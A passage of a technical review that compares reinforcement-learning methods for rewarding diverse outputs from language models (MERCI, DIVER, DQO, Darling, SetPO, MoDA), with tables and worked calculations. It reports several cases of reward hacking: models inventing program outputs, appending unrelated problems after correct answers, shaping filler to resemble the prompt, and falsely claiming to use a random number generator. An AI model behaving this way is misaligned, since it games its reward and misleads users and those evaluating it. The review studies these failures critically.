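Early tests showed what the estimated counts picked out. The second network gave high novelty to new lines of argument and technical terms, but also to Python code and its outputs. The model had no way to run code, so it had made up the outputs itself. MERCI therefore applies three filters:

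1. It keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty in each solution.
2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It excludes content unrelated to solving the problem, including Python code in mathematics without tools, meaningless repetition and rare characters.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The number of attempts for pass@k ranges from 8 to 256, depending on the benchmark.

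| Training | Accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.2% |
| MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| MERCI without filters 1 and 2 | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| MERCI without filter 3 | 38.9% | 63.8% |

(The paper gives GRPO's average pass@k as 65.8%, but the six listed scores average 65.2%.) Without the third filter, MERCI did worse than ordinary GRPO on both measures. The estimated counts evidently didn't distinguish new arguments from made-up program output, and the improvement depended on a handwritten rule.

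MERCI also handles a group of wrong answers better than the surprise bonus does. It adds its bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages, and the bonus can change each advantage by at most half. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 can rise only to −0.29. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the bonus has no effect. The same is true when all four are correct, so MERCI doesn't encourage a second method on questions the model always solves.

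Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write database queries. On Spider, a benchmark not used in training, MERCI raised the single-answer score from 74.7% to 78.0%. Pass@16 rose from 82.9% to 85.6%, but the model had scored 94.6% before any reinforcement learning, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the coverage that training had removed.

### Rewarding only correct answers

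*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVER, a method that gives a bonus for diversity and has two measures of it. Textual diversity is one minus BLEU, a word-overlap score, averaged over the other answers in the group. Equational diversity is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with four unique formulas out of ten scores 0.4. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the program compares formulas as strings of symbols, so a solution that uses t instead of x throughout could count as almost entirely new.

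DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds the result only to the reward of correct answers. The bonus is therefore at most 0.065, on top of a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the multiplier shrinks during training.

Hu and colleagues tested the restriction to correct answers by giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones. In both cases, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write long solutions because they score higher for diversity. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor, so length was not the only problem. We would expect this from the example of the four wrong answers, because a length penalty removes only one of the ways answers can differ.

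The restriction solves the problem for wrong answers, but the same magnification still occurs when every answer is correct. If four correct answers have rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, their advantages again run from −1.34 to 1.34. Training then makes the most ordinary correct solution less likely only because it resembles the others. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the share of questions with all eight answers correct did grow more slowly than with the competing methods. The magnification may also explain why accuracy hardly depended on the size of the multiplier, which cancels out in these groups.

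Pushing the model away from a good but common solution helps if the alternatives are different methods, but not if they differ only in wording or in filler after the answer. The cap gives some protection, because answers that score above 0.65 all earn the same bonus.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER with both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and 41.8% for the covariance method from Cui and colleagues. On four other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DIVER scored about 1.5 points higher than the clipping baseline. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, DIVER solved 26 of the 30, while the untrained model solved 24 and the clipping baseline solved 23.

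### Safeguards from theory and from experience

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that their bonus can't change which policy is best, whatever its weight. They rely on an older result about rewarding a program for each change in a score. In a task that ends, such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if the score has the same value at every ending, because the changes then add up to the same total whatever the program does. But by Hu and colleagues' own derivation, DIVER's changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer. The bonus therefore adds diversity to the reward, which can change the best policy. With a weight of 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.8 would earn 1.6 and a correct one with a diversity of 0.2 only 1.4.

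The theorem therefore doesn't protect the model, and the experiment with wrong answers confirms that another safeguard is needed. Hu and colleagues have a sound reason for their restriction, since variety is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems. They fairly describe the restriction and the cap as simple heuristics.

MERCI's limit on the advantage also has a clear rationale, because it works whatever the bonus measures. The exclusion of Python looks more like a fix for a specific problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the third filter as removing material written "solely to chase the bonus", which suggests that they had seen the model do this. They also say the filter may need to differ between tasks. Anyone applying MERCI to a new subject would first have to read the model's output and decide which novelties are worthless, much as the designers of a Rainbow Teaming grid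 have to decide which differences matter.

### Whether the solutions were different

The higher pass@k scores don't show how many methods the models used, and in DIVER's own comparison, higher measured diversity didn't mean more problems solved. The clipping baseline scored higher than DIVER on both diversity measures (0.81 against 0.70 for text and 0.58 against 0.48 for formulas), but it was less accurate and had a lower pass@8 (57.4% against 60.8%).

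Hu and colleagues argue that the measures capture more than surface variation because they rank the methods in much the same order as embedding similarity does. They also had another language model rank the solutions, and it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. But its criteria were completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, none of which measures whether solutions differ from each other.

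The paper also presents two DIVER solutions to a counting problem as an example of diverse reasoning. The problem asks for the shortest length at which there are at least 2,009 lists of real numbers whose product equals the square of each number in the list. Both solutions argue that every number must be 1 or −1, that the number of −1s must be even, and that there are therefore 2^(k−1) such lists of length k. One solution gets this count by noting that half of all sign patterns qualify, while the other adds up binomial coefficients. Both overlook the all-zero list, but including it doesn't change the final answer of 12, so a check of that answer would pass both solutions.

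## Diversity Quality Optimization: filler after the correct answer

DIVER scores each answer by its average difference from the others in its group. In *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue that such averages can be high even when a group contains only two kinds of answer. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), instead rewards the volume that the answers' embeddings span together. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, under the new title mentioned earlier.

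The volume reward produced more variety than a reward based on average distance. But when Chen and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics and checked only its final answers, the model learned to solve the problem and then continue with unrelated text.

All the trained models were very small. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math worked on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote news summaries, short stories from keywords, and responses to instructions from the Dolly dataset (not the Dolly chatbot in the red-teaming experiments).

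### Volume instead of average distance

DQO samples several answers to the same prompt, four in the main experiments, and computes an embedding of length 1 for each. A similarity matrix L then lists the cosine similarity of every pair. For two answers with similarity s, its determinant is

det L = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

The two embeddings form two sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is the square of its area. The determinant falls from a maximum of 1 when the embeddings are at right angles (s = 0) to 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, and to 0 when the answers are identical (s = 1) and the parallelogram is flat. Three embeddings form a slanted box, and larger groups form its equivalent in more dimensions. A single exact copy flattens the box and makes the determinant 0, however far apart the other answers are.

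This measure comes from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) had already used the logarithm of a determinant to measure the variety of training data. DQO trains a model to raise the score, so any flaw in the measure matters more than it does when scoring a fixed dataset.

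The table compares three arrangements of four embeddings. The last column adds the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), as DQO does in training.

| Four embeddings | Mean cosine distance | det L | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, and two identical ones pointing the opposite way | 1.33 | 0 | 5 |
| Pointing to the four corners of a regular tetrahedron | 1.33 | 0 | 12.7 |
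| All at right angles to each other | 1 | 1 | 16 |

In the first row, two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 2, so the mean is 8/6, or 1.33. No set of four embeddings can score higher. A model that alternates between two opposite answers therefore earns the maximum and gains nothing from finding a third. The determinant reverses the ranking, putting the two clusters last.

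The determinant treats two embeddings that point in opposite directions as copies, because both lie on the same line. This probably matters little in practice, because Chen and colleagues got much the same results with a Gaussian similarity function, which treats opposite embeddings as the most different.

### What a single answer earns

DQO maximises the answers' total quality reward plus α times the logarithm of the determinant, where α sets the weight of diversity. If two answers are nearly identical, the determinant is close to zero, so its logarithm is a large negative number, which made training unstable. Adding the identity matrix prevents this. For four answers, the logarithm then lies between 1.61, when all are identical, and 2.77, when all are at right angles to each other.

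To decide how much each answer contributed, the program calculates the determinant again without it. Answer i earns

rᵢ + α log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where rᵢ is its quality reward and L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix of the other answers. Suppose three answers recommend Tokyo in the same words, and a fourth recommends Hanoi and has an embedding at right angles to theirs. The determinant for the whole group is 8. It falls to 4 without Hanoi, so Hanoi earns log 2, or 0.69. It falls only to 6 without one of the Tokyo answers, so each of those earns 0.29. With α at 1, the Hanoi answer has a lead of 0.41 from diversity alone. Chen and colleagues divide the quality rewards by the highest value they observed, which makes the best answer worth about 1, so a much better Tokyo answer could still win.

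They also describe the balance between quality and diversity geometrically. When α equals the weight of the KL penalty, quality acts as the length of an answer's embedding, and the ideal policy produces each group of answers with a probability proportional to its squared volume. Two embeddings of length 2 at an angle of 30° span an area of 2, while two of length 1 at right angles span an area of 1. The ideal policy can therefore be more likely to produce two good answers than two mediocre ones that differ more.

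An ordinary language model can't reach that ideal, because it assumes that the model chooses all four answers together. The model draws each answer independently, so it can't take the earlier ones into account to avoid repeating them. Training can only make repeats less frequent, by spreading the model's probability over more answers.

### The city test

To compare the two diversity measures, Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then sampled 100 recommendations from each. The effective number of cities is e raised to the entropy of the recommendations.

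| Training | Cities recommended | Different cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| DQO with average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 4 | 3.0 |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 11 | 4.6 |

The determinant clearly did best, but the count of 11 cities exaggerates its lead over average distance. Seven of the 11 appeared only once, and three cities made up 86 of the 100 recommendations. The effective number of cities, which gives rare cities little weight, was about 50% higher with the determinant than with average distance. Both diversity measures did much better than GRPO, which recommended Tokyo almost every time.

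Chen and colleagues attribute the average-distance result to the two-cluster problem. Two cities do dominate, as their analysis predicts, but New Orleans and Asheville are both in the southern United States and don't seem like the two most distant answers a model could find. The distance may come partly from the reasons given for each city, since the embedding covers those too. To confirm the explanation, the researchers would have to show that the embeddings form two distant groups.

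City names are also an unusually easy case, because anyone can count them and see when the measure has produced a new answer. In a mathematical solution, a different embedding may come from a new method or from text unrelated to the solution.

### Correct answers followed by unrelated problems

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues first used a verifiable reward that depended only on the final answer. The model learned to give a correct answer and then write "random or irrelevant contents". In one published example, it correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, repeats the answer, and then starts an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

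The check used only the final number, but the embedding covered the whole response, so the model could add sentences to make the response look different without penalty.

Clean solutions to an easy problem, on the other hand, earn very little for diversity. If four correct solutions all have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and one of them adds a paragraph on another subject, its similarity to the rest might fall to 0.5. DQO's formula then gives the padded response 0.59 for diversity and each clean one 0.32. All four have the same reward for correctness, so only the diversity term separates them. Relative to the group's average, the padded response has an advantage of 0.21 and each clean one −0.07, so training makes the clean solutions less likely.

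A truly different method can earn the model less reward than padding. It still concerns the same coins and numbers, so its similarity to the other solutions might be 0.8, which would earn it 0.41 for diversity while the others earn 0.29. If the unfamiliar method also raises the risk of a wrong answer by 20 percentage points, the model loses 0.2 in expected reward and gains only 0.12. Filler gains more and doesn't add to that risk, because it comes after the answer.

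The model also had to write some filler by chance before training could reinforce it. This was probably easy for a model trained on large amounts of mathematics, where one solved problem often follows another. The unrelated question in the example is itself a mathematics problem.

Hu and colleagues gave their diversity bonus only to correct answers, but that wouldn't prevent this kind of padding, because the padded answers are correct. A minimum quality standard wouldn't help either if quality depended only on the final number.

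Chen and colleagues print two examples of the model padding its answers but don't report how often it did so. They conclude that an outcome reward is inherently open to this kind of reward hacking when combined with another objective.

### Multiplying diversity by similarity to the prompt

To fix this, they first multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt. A paragraph about an unrelated subject should lower that similarity and therefore the diversity reward.

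The model got around this by making the filler resemble the prompt. One problem asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The model correctly answered five hours, then wrote and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. The new problem used the same name, the same unit of time and similar arithmetic. It ended with a word-for-word copy of the prompt's instruction to think step by step and put the final answer after a marker. These similarities probably raised the similarity score, although the new problem added nothing useful to the answer.

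The following invented figures show how the incentive changed. They apply DQO's formula to a group of four responses, one with filler and three without.

| Filler in one of the four responses | Diversity credit | Similarity to the prompt | Product | Product for a clean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an unrelated subject | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| A new problem about Bobby | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

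Multiplying by similarity to the prompt makes unrelated filler slightly less rewarding than a solution without filler. Filler about Bobby still gets a high reward because it is similar to the prompt but different from the other responses. For example, the model can write about his dog in one response and his holiday in the next.

The remedy failed because similarity to the prompt measures whether a text is on the same topic, while Chen and colleagues needed to measure whether it helped answer the question. Yang and colleagues warn in their survey that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. The copied instruction is a clear example, since the original reward did not encourage the model to repeat the prompt.

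Another possible remedy is to embed only the text up to the final answer, which would remove the reward for anything written afterwards. The model might then put its filler before the answer, where it could still change the embedding. A length penalty, like the one Beutel and colleagues used in red-teaming, would discourage both kinds of filler, but also correct methods that take longer to write out.

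### Rewarding the quality of the whole response

Chen and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when they replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response. They used this model, a 1-billion-parameter network from the Skywork series, for all their main results, including those on GSM8K.

The reward model can discourage filler by lowering the quality score of padded responses. In the example with Gretchen's coins, the padded response earned 0.28 more diversity credit than the clean one. If the reward model lowers the padded response's quality score by more than 0.28, the clean solution earns more in total and training favours it. Whether the reward model prevents padding therefore depends on the size of the diversity reward as well as on what text the model is given to score.

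Chen and colleagues varied α and the weight on the identity matrix in tests on Dolly, which show what happens when the diversity reward is too large. A smaller identity weight strengthens the diversity reward because near-copies then push the determinant much closer to zero. The second column gives the diversity lead that the Hanoi answer would have over a Tokyo answer at each setting. Quality is the reward model's score for one response or for the best of ten.

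| α and identity weight | Lead of the Hanoi answer | Distinct-4 | Quality, one response | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 8.77 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 6.31 | 8.72 |
| 1 and 1 (default) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |

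Up to a lead of about 0.8, the wording became more varied without lowering quality. In the last row, the lead is about twice the best possible quality score, so a unique but poor response beats an excellent one that resembles the others. Distinct-4 reached 0.96, meaning hardly any four-word sequence occurred twice in ten responses to the same instruction. Quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten responses scored 6.38, well below the 8.39 that PPO achieved without a diversity reward.

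The paper doesn't show the responses in the last row. They may have been incoherent, irrelevant or padded. Whatever the cause, quality fell even though the reward model processed each response in full.

(The score of 6.56 for the default setting can't safely be compared with PPO's single-response score of 5.65. Elsewhere in the paper, the same setting has a score of 5.92, with nearly identical figures for diversity and for the best of ten.)

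Reward models also cause problems that checking the final answer doesn't. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on mathematics often add many correct but unnecessary steps to raise their reward-model scores, without becoming more accurate. These steps are also filler, but harder to spot than a question about a dog. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than those trained partly on rule-based rewards.

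A model that judges text can also miss nonsense. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models inserted stray non-English tokens into stories when their reward came from their own verification of the text. Neither of the two studies rewarded diversity as DQO does, but both suggest that a reward based on the whole text works only as well as the model that evaluates it.

In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with the known solution almost without error, whereas a small reward model may score a well-written wrong solution above a correct one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reward model limits DQO's use in reasoning, where outcome rewards are standard. They don't report a test that combines an exact check of the answer with a reward model for the rest of the text.

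### Varied wording and solved problems

On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues compared DQO with two other methods that reward diversity. GRPO-entropy, from *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yao and colleagues, 2025), rewards token-level variety only in correct answers. GRPO-likelihood, as its name suggests, bases its adjustment on each answer's probability under the policy. The table also includes two DQO runs with a smaller identity weight.

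| Training | Distinct-4 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| GRPO-entropy | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO, default | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, α = 1, identity weight 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3% | 93.9% |
| GRPO-likelihood | 0.86 | 50.9% | 80.4% |
| DQO, α = 2, identity weight 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5% | 91.3% |

GRPO-likelihood produced far more varied wording than GRPO but solved fewer problems, even with ten attempts. Much of its variety must have been in wrong or useless text. The last DQO run had almost the same distinct-4 score as GRPO-likelihood, yet it solved 91.3% of the problems within ten attempts. A reader therefore can't judge from wording alone whether a diversity reward has helped.

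DQO's default setting raised pass@10 by 3.3 points over GRPO and left pass@1 almost unchanged. This is better evidence of useful variety than any of the wording scores. The run with a distinct-4 score of 0.79 had the highest pass@10 in the table, but its pass@1 was 3.5 points lower. A higher pass@10 can also come from fewer mistakes on problems the model could already solve, so we can't conclude from these figures that it learned new methods.

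Chen and colleagues claim that DQO was the only method to combine high diversity with high quality on both GSM8K and Dolly. GRPO-likelihood did about as well as DQO on Dolly but poorly on GSM8K (see the table). GRPO-entropy had the lowest quality of the four methods on Dolly, but it solved slightly more GSM8K problems than the default DQO, with one attempt or ten. The comparison also favours DQO because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for their own method but took the settings for GRPO-likelihood and GRPO-entropy from the original papers. GRPO-likelihood might have done much better with a smaller adjustment.

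The number of answers per group mattered too. On Dolly, DQO with only two answers per prompt had a distinct-4 score of 0.62, slightly below PPO's 0.64, and its best of ten responses was also worse than PPO's. With two answers, the determinant depends on a single similarity, so it adds little. Eight answers raised distinct-4 to 0.79 but required generating twice as many answers as the default setting. The diversity calculation itself made each training step about 7% longer for short stories and hardly any longer for the other tasks.

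### What human readers and GPT-4o mini noticed

Chen and colleagues also asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to compare the trained models. The human study covered 18 prompts, with five each from GSM8K, Dolly and the story task, and three from the summarisation task. For each prompt, participants saw four responses from the DQO model and four from a model trained only for quality, in random order. They rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores favouring DQO.

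The human scores favoured DQO on 17 of the 18 prompts and were exactly 0.5 on the other. Even in such a small sample, that consistency makes it very unlikely that readers saw no difference. The average score was 0.66, so the preference was moderate. The paper doesn't state how many people took part or how much they disagreed.

Chen and colleagues also meant the study to show that GPT-4o mini could stand in for human readers. They describe its scores and the human scores as highly correlated, but the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.41. With 18 prompts, a correlation of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. GPT-4o mini did favour DQO on 16 of the 17 prompts where people did. It seems able to identify which model is more varied overall, but not which prompts show a large difference. On one prompt, for example, it gave DQO a score of 0.80 and people gave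 it 0.51.

Neither the participants nor GPT-4o mini had to separate differences in content from differences in wording. GPT-4o mini had to give a diversity score without being given a definition of diversity. Its explanations, printed in the paper, refer largely to surface features. On GSM8K, it gave GRPO 0.2 because the solutions kept opening with phrases such as "To solve this problem, we'll break it down". It gave DQO 0.5, partly for phrases that introduced numbered steps or named an unknown quantity. On Dolly, it praised DQO's varied formatting and occasional humour.

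Chen and colleagues take these scores as evidence of improvement in meaning. The explanation for the story task partly supports this view, because the DQO model's stories had new characters with different professions and histories, while many of the other model's stories began with an older woman pausing. But according to GPT-4o mini, DQO's stories also shared a premise, with a retired person looking back on the past.

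## Darling and its successors: judging difference by meaning

DQO compared whole responses with a general-purpose embedding, so a new problem about Bobby's dog counted as variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier only to decide whether two responses to the same prompt amount to the same answer. Their method, Darling, came out of Meta in September 2025 and improved both quality and diversity in writing and mathematics. However, the classifier for open-ended prompts disagrees with people about a fifth of the time, and some of the new variety is in the reasons a model gives while repeating the same answer.

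### How the classifier groups answers

The labels for open-ended prompts came from annotators for NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many good answers, who had judged whether pairs of responses meant the same thing. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 of those pairs and tested it on another 100. Its judgments matched the annotators' 78% of the time, about as often as those of NoveltyBench's own classifier (79%). The new network can process up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for NoveltyBench's classifier. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the annotators less often.

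For mathematics, the researchers collected solutions from eight models and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label whether two solutions used different strategies. A second classifier, trained on those labels, matched 89% of them on 200 test examples. This figure measures agreement with Llama, not with people, so it doesn't show that the second classifier is the better one. Llama's instructions also defined difference generously, counting two solutions with the same general approach as different if they differed in an important intermediate step.

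During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a response's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it. In the paper's example of four programming jokes, two play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes have nothing in common with any other joke, so each has a diversity of 1.

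Darling's diversity measure is a form of average pairwise distance, which Chen and colleagues criticised because responses in two far-apart clusters can get the top score. Darling avoids this problem because its distance is always 0 or 1. Eight responses split evenly between two answers have a diversity of 4/7, or 0.57, while eight different answers have a diversity of 1, so the model gains from finding a third answer. The drawback is that a slight difference counts as much as a large one.

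Eight responses make 28 pairs, and at the error rate in the human-labelled test the classifier would misjudge about six of them. Random mistakes only add noise, but if the classifier regularly takes some kind of paraphrase for a new answer, the model will learn to write that kind of paraphrase. (People don't fully agree on such questions either, as the human labels in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* showed.)

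### When a poor but unusual answer wins

Darling multiplies a response's quality score by its diversity score, as Beutel and colleagues did in red-teaming, though adding the two is more common. In the invented figures below, the common answer has a quality of 0.8, and a poor but unusual answer has a quality of 0.2.

| Group | Response | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
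| Four responses, three alike | Common | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| | Unusual | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Eight responses, seven alike | Common | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| | Unusual | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

In the group of four, multiplying stops the poor answer from winning, as it did in the red-teaming example. In the group of eight, the poor answer wins either way. When seven responses are alike, each one's quality score is divided by seven, so the odd one out wins if its quality score is more than a seventh of theirs. Multiplication therefore protects least when a model has nearly collapsed. It protects completely only if bad answers score zero, as wrong answers do in mathematics.

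Multiplication has two other side effects. If all eight responses are equivalent, they all earn zero, and the model can't learn which version is best. And because reward models can give negative scores, the formula as printed would favour repeating bad answers. A response with a quality of −2 would earn −2 if it is unique but only −0.29 if it is one of seven copies.

Darling multiplies its quality and diversity scores, but adding them instead made little difference. When Li and colleagues rescaled the two scores to the same mean and spread and then added them, the model gave an average of 5.23 different answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 with multiplication, and its quality was similar. They prefer multiplication because it needs no tuning of weights.

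Darling's choice not to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation mattered more. When the researchers restored that step, the number of different answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35. They explain that when eight responses are about equally good, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise from the reward model, and the division magnifies them.

### Results in writing and following instructions

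Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response to a reference response. EQ-Bench rates creative writing using comparisons by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench | Different answers, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
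| with GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with Darling | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO made the smaller model much better but also much more repetitive. Darling improved its quality further and restored the lost variety. The researchers attribute the extra quality to wider exploration during training. The improvement did not extend to Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and programming prompts, where the smaller model scored 31.1% with Darling and 33.9% with GRPO, a difference within the margins of error.

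People judged only the pairs used to train and test the classifier, while language models judged the quality of the finished writing. The last column also measures something close to what Darling was trained to increase, because NoveltyBench's classifier and Darling's were trained on the same collection of human labels.

The published examples show mixed results. When a user asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times before Darling training. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. That is an improvement, but the user had said they didn't need to hear the whole thought process, and all four new answers justify the choice at length. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, though someone looking for a shop would probably count them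 as one.

When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the untrained model gave 53 every time. The trained model gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of these four answers included the claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. A model that only writes text has no such generator, so the claims were false. The explanations were also unnecessary, but their variety may have helped the responses count as different.

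### Mathematics and the word-based alternative

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With the smaller model, they also tried replacing the classifier with the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The next table compares the three rewards and includes the writing results from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

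| Reward | AlpacaEval | Different answers | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × unique word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

On writing tasks, the word-based reward nearly matched Darling on AlpacaEval and beat it on creative writing in Arena-Hard (71.9% against 68.8%). Darling's advantage there was that its classifier led to more different answers. In mathematics, the word-based reward lowered pass@1 and barely raised pass@128, while Darling improved both.

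The researchers found that the model often earned the word-based reward by switching to another language or by commenting on the problem after solving it. In the published example, it gives its final answer, 8, then adds headed paragraphs on the tough parts, what it learned and how it would rate the difficulty. DQO produced the same kind of filler. Multiplying by quality couldn't prevent this, because a padded correct solution still scores 1. Padding is less likely to raise the reward from the mathematics classifier, because comments after the answer don't change the strategy.

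For the 14-billion-parameter model, Darling raised average pass@128 from 60.0% to 70.2%. The paper reports a 1.9-point gain in pass@1, but the gain calculated from its detailed scores is 3.9 points. Three of the four test sets have only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain on one of them means three more problems solved. These gains are good evidence of useful variety, though not necessarily of new strategies.

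### SetPO: paying for a contribution to the set

In February 2026, a different group with the same leading surnames, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, returned to embeddings but changed how each answer earns its credit. They calculate the average similarity m between each reasoning trace and the others in its group. The group's diversity D is the average of −log(1 + m), and a trace's credit is

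sᵢ = D(whole group) − D(group without trace i)

Suppose three of four traces are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0 to them. The group's diversity is −0.38. Removing the fourth trace lowers it to −0.69, so that trace's reward is 0.31. Removing one of the identical traces raises it to −0.27, so each of those receives −0.11, which is a penalty and not just a smaller reward.

Like SetPO, DQO scores a whole group of answers and credits each one by how much the score changes when it is left out, so the SetPO paper seems wrong to call its objective the first explicit diversity objective for a whole set. A more useful difference is that SetPO adds the credit after GRPO has calculated the advantages, as MERCI does with its bonus, so a small standard deviation can't magnify it. But right and wrong answers both receive the credit, so training can reinforce an unusual trace even when the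 whole group is wrong. Combining SetPO with DAPO avoids this, because DAPO discards questions that the model always or never solves. SetPO doesn't rule out padding after the answer, with or without DAPO.

The SetPO paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on school mathematics and averaged the results over five random seeds. Across six benchmarks, SetPO raised average pass@1 from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the diversity of solutions to AIME 2024 problems on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the SetPO models higher scores.

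Their results on Countdown puzzles are better evidence because a program can check every solution. With seven attempts per puzzle in training, a 3-billion-parameter model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 puzzles, compared with 351 for GRPO. On those puzzles, it found an average of 3.5 solutions instead of 2.3. If the count treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as different, some of this variety is trivial, but none of it is gibberish or a wrong answer.

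### A quality threshold and a list of penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes MoDA, a method that makes six copies of a prompt, each assigning the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". Each response earns a larger diversity reward the farther its embedding is from its nearest neighbour in the group, but responses below a quality threshold get no diversity reward. Without a role, the model is meant to behave normally. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the MoDA-trained model produced 40 different shades, while the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced about 18.

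The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the original model, and the threshold is

lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

With scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α at 0.5, the threshold is 3, so a response can score below the original model's average and still earn the diversity reward. Above the threshold, quality matters little because diversity has a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so keeping responses good depends almost entirely on the threshold. For example, a response with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour earns 10 points for diversity, while the listed settings seem to cap the quality reward at 0.5.

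An ablation measures the effect of removing it. The diversity column gives the effective number of different responses out of ten, and accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks.

| Training | Diversity | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.82 | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity only | 9.77 | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 2.33 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
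| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 9.64 | 64.5% | 5.7% |
| Quality threshold (MoDA) | 2.69 | 73.2% | 71.6% |

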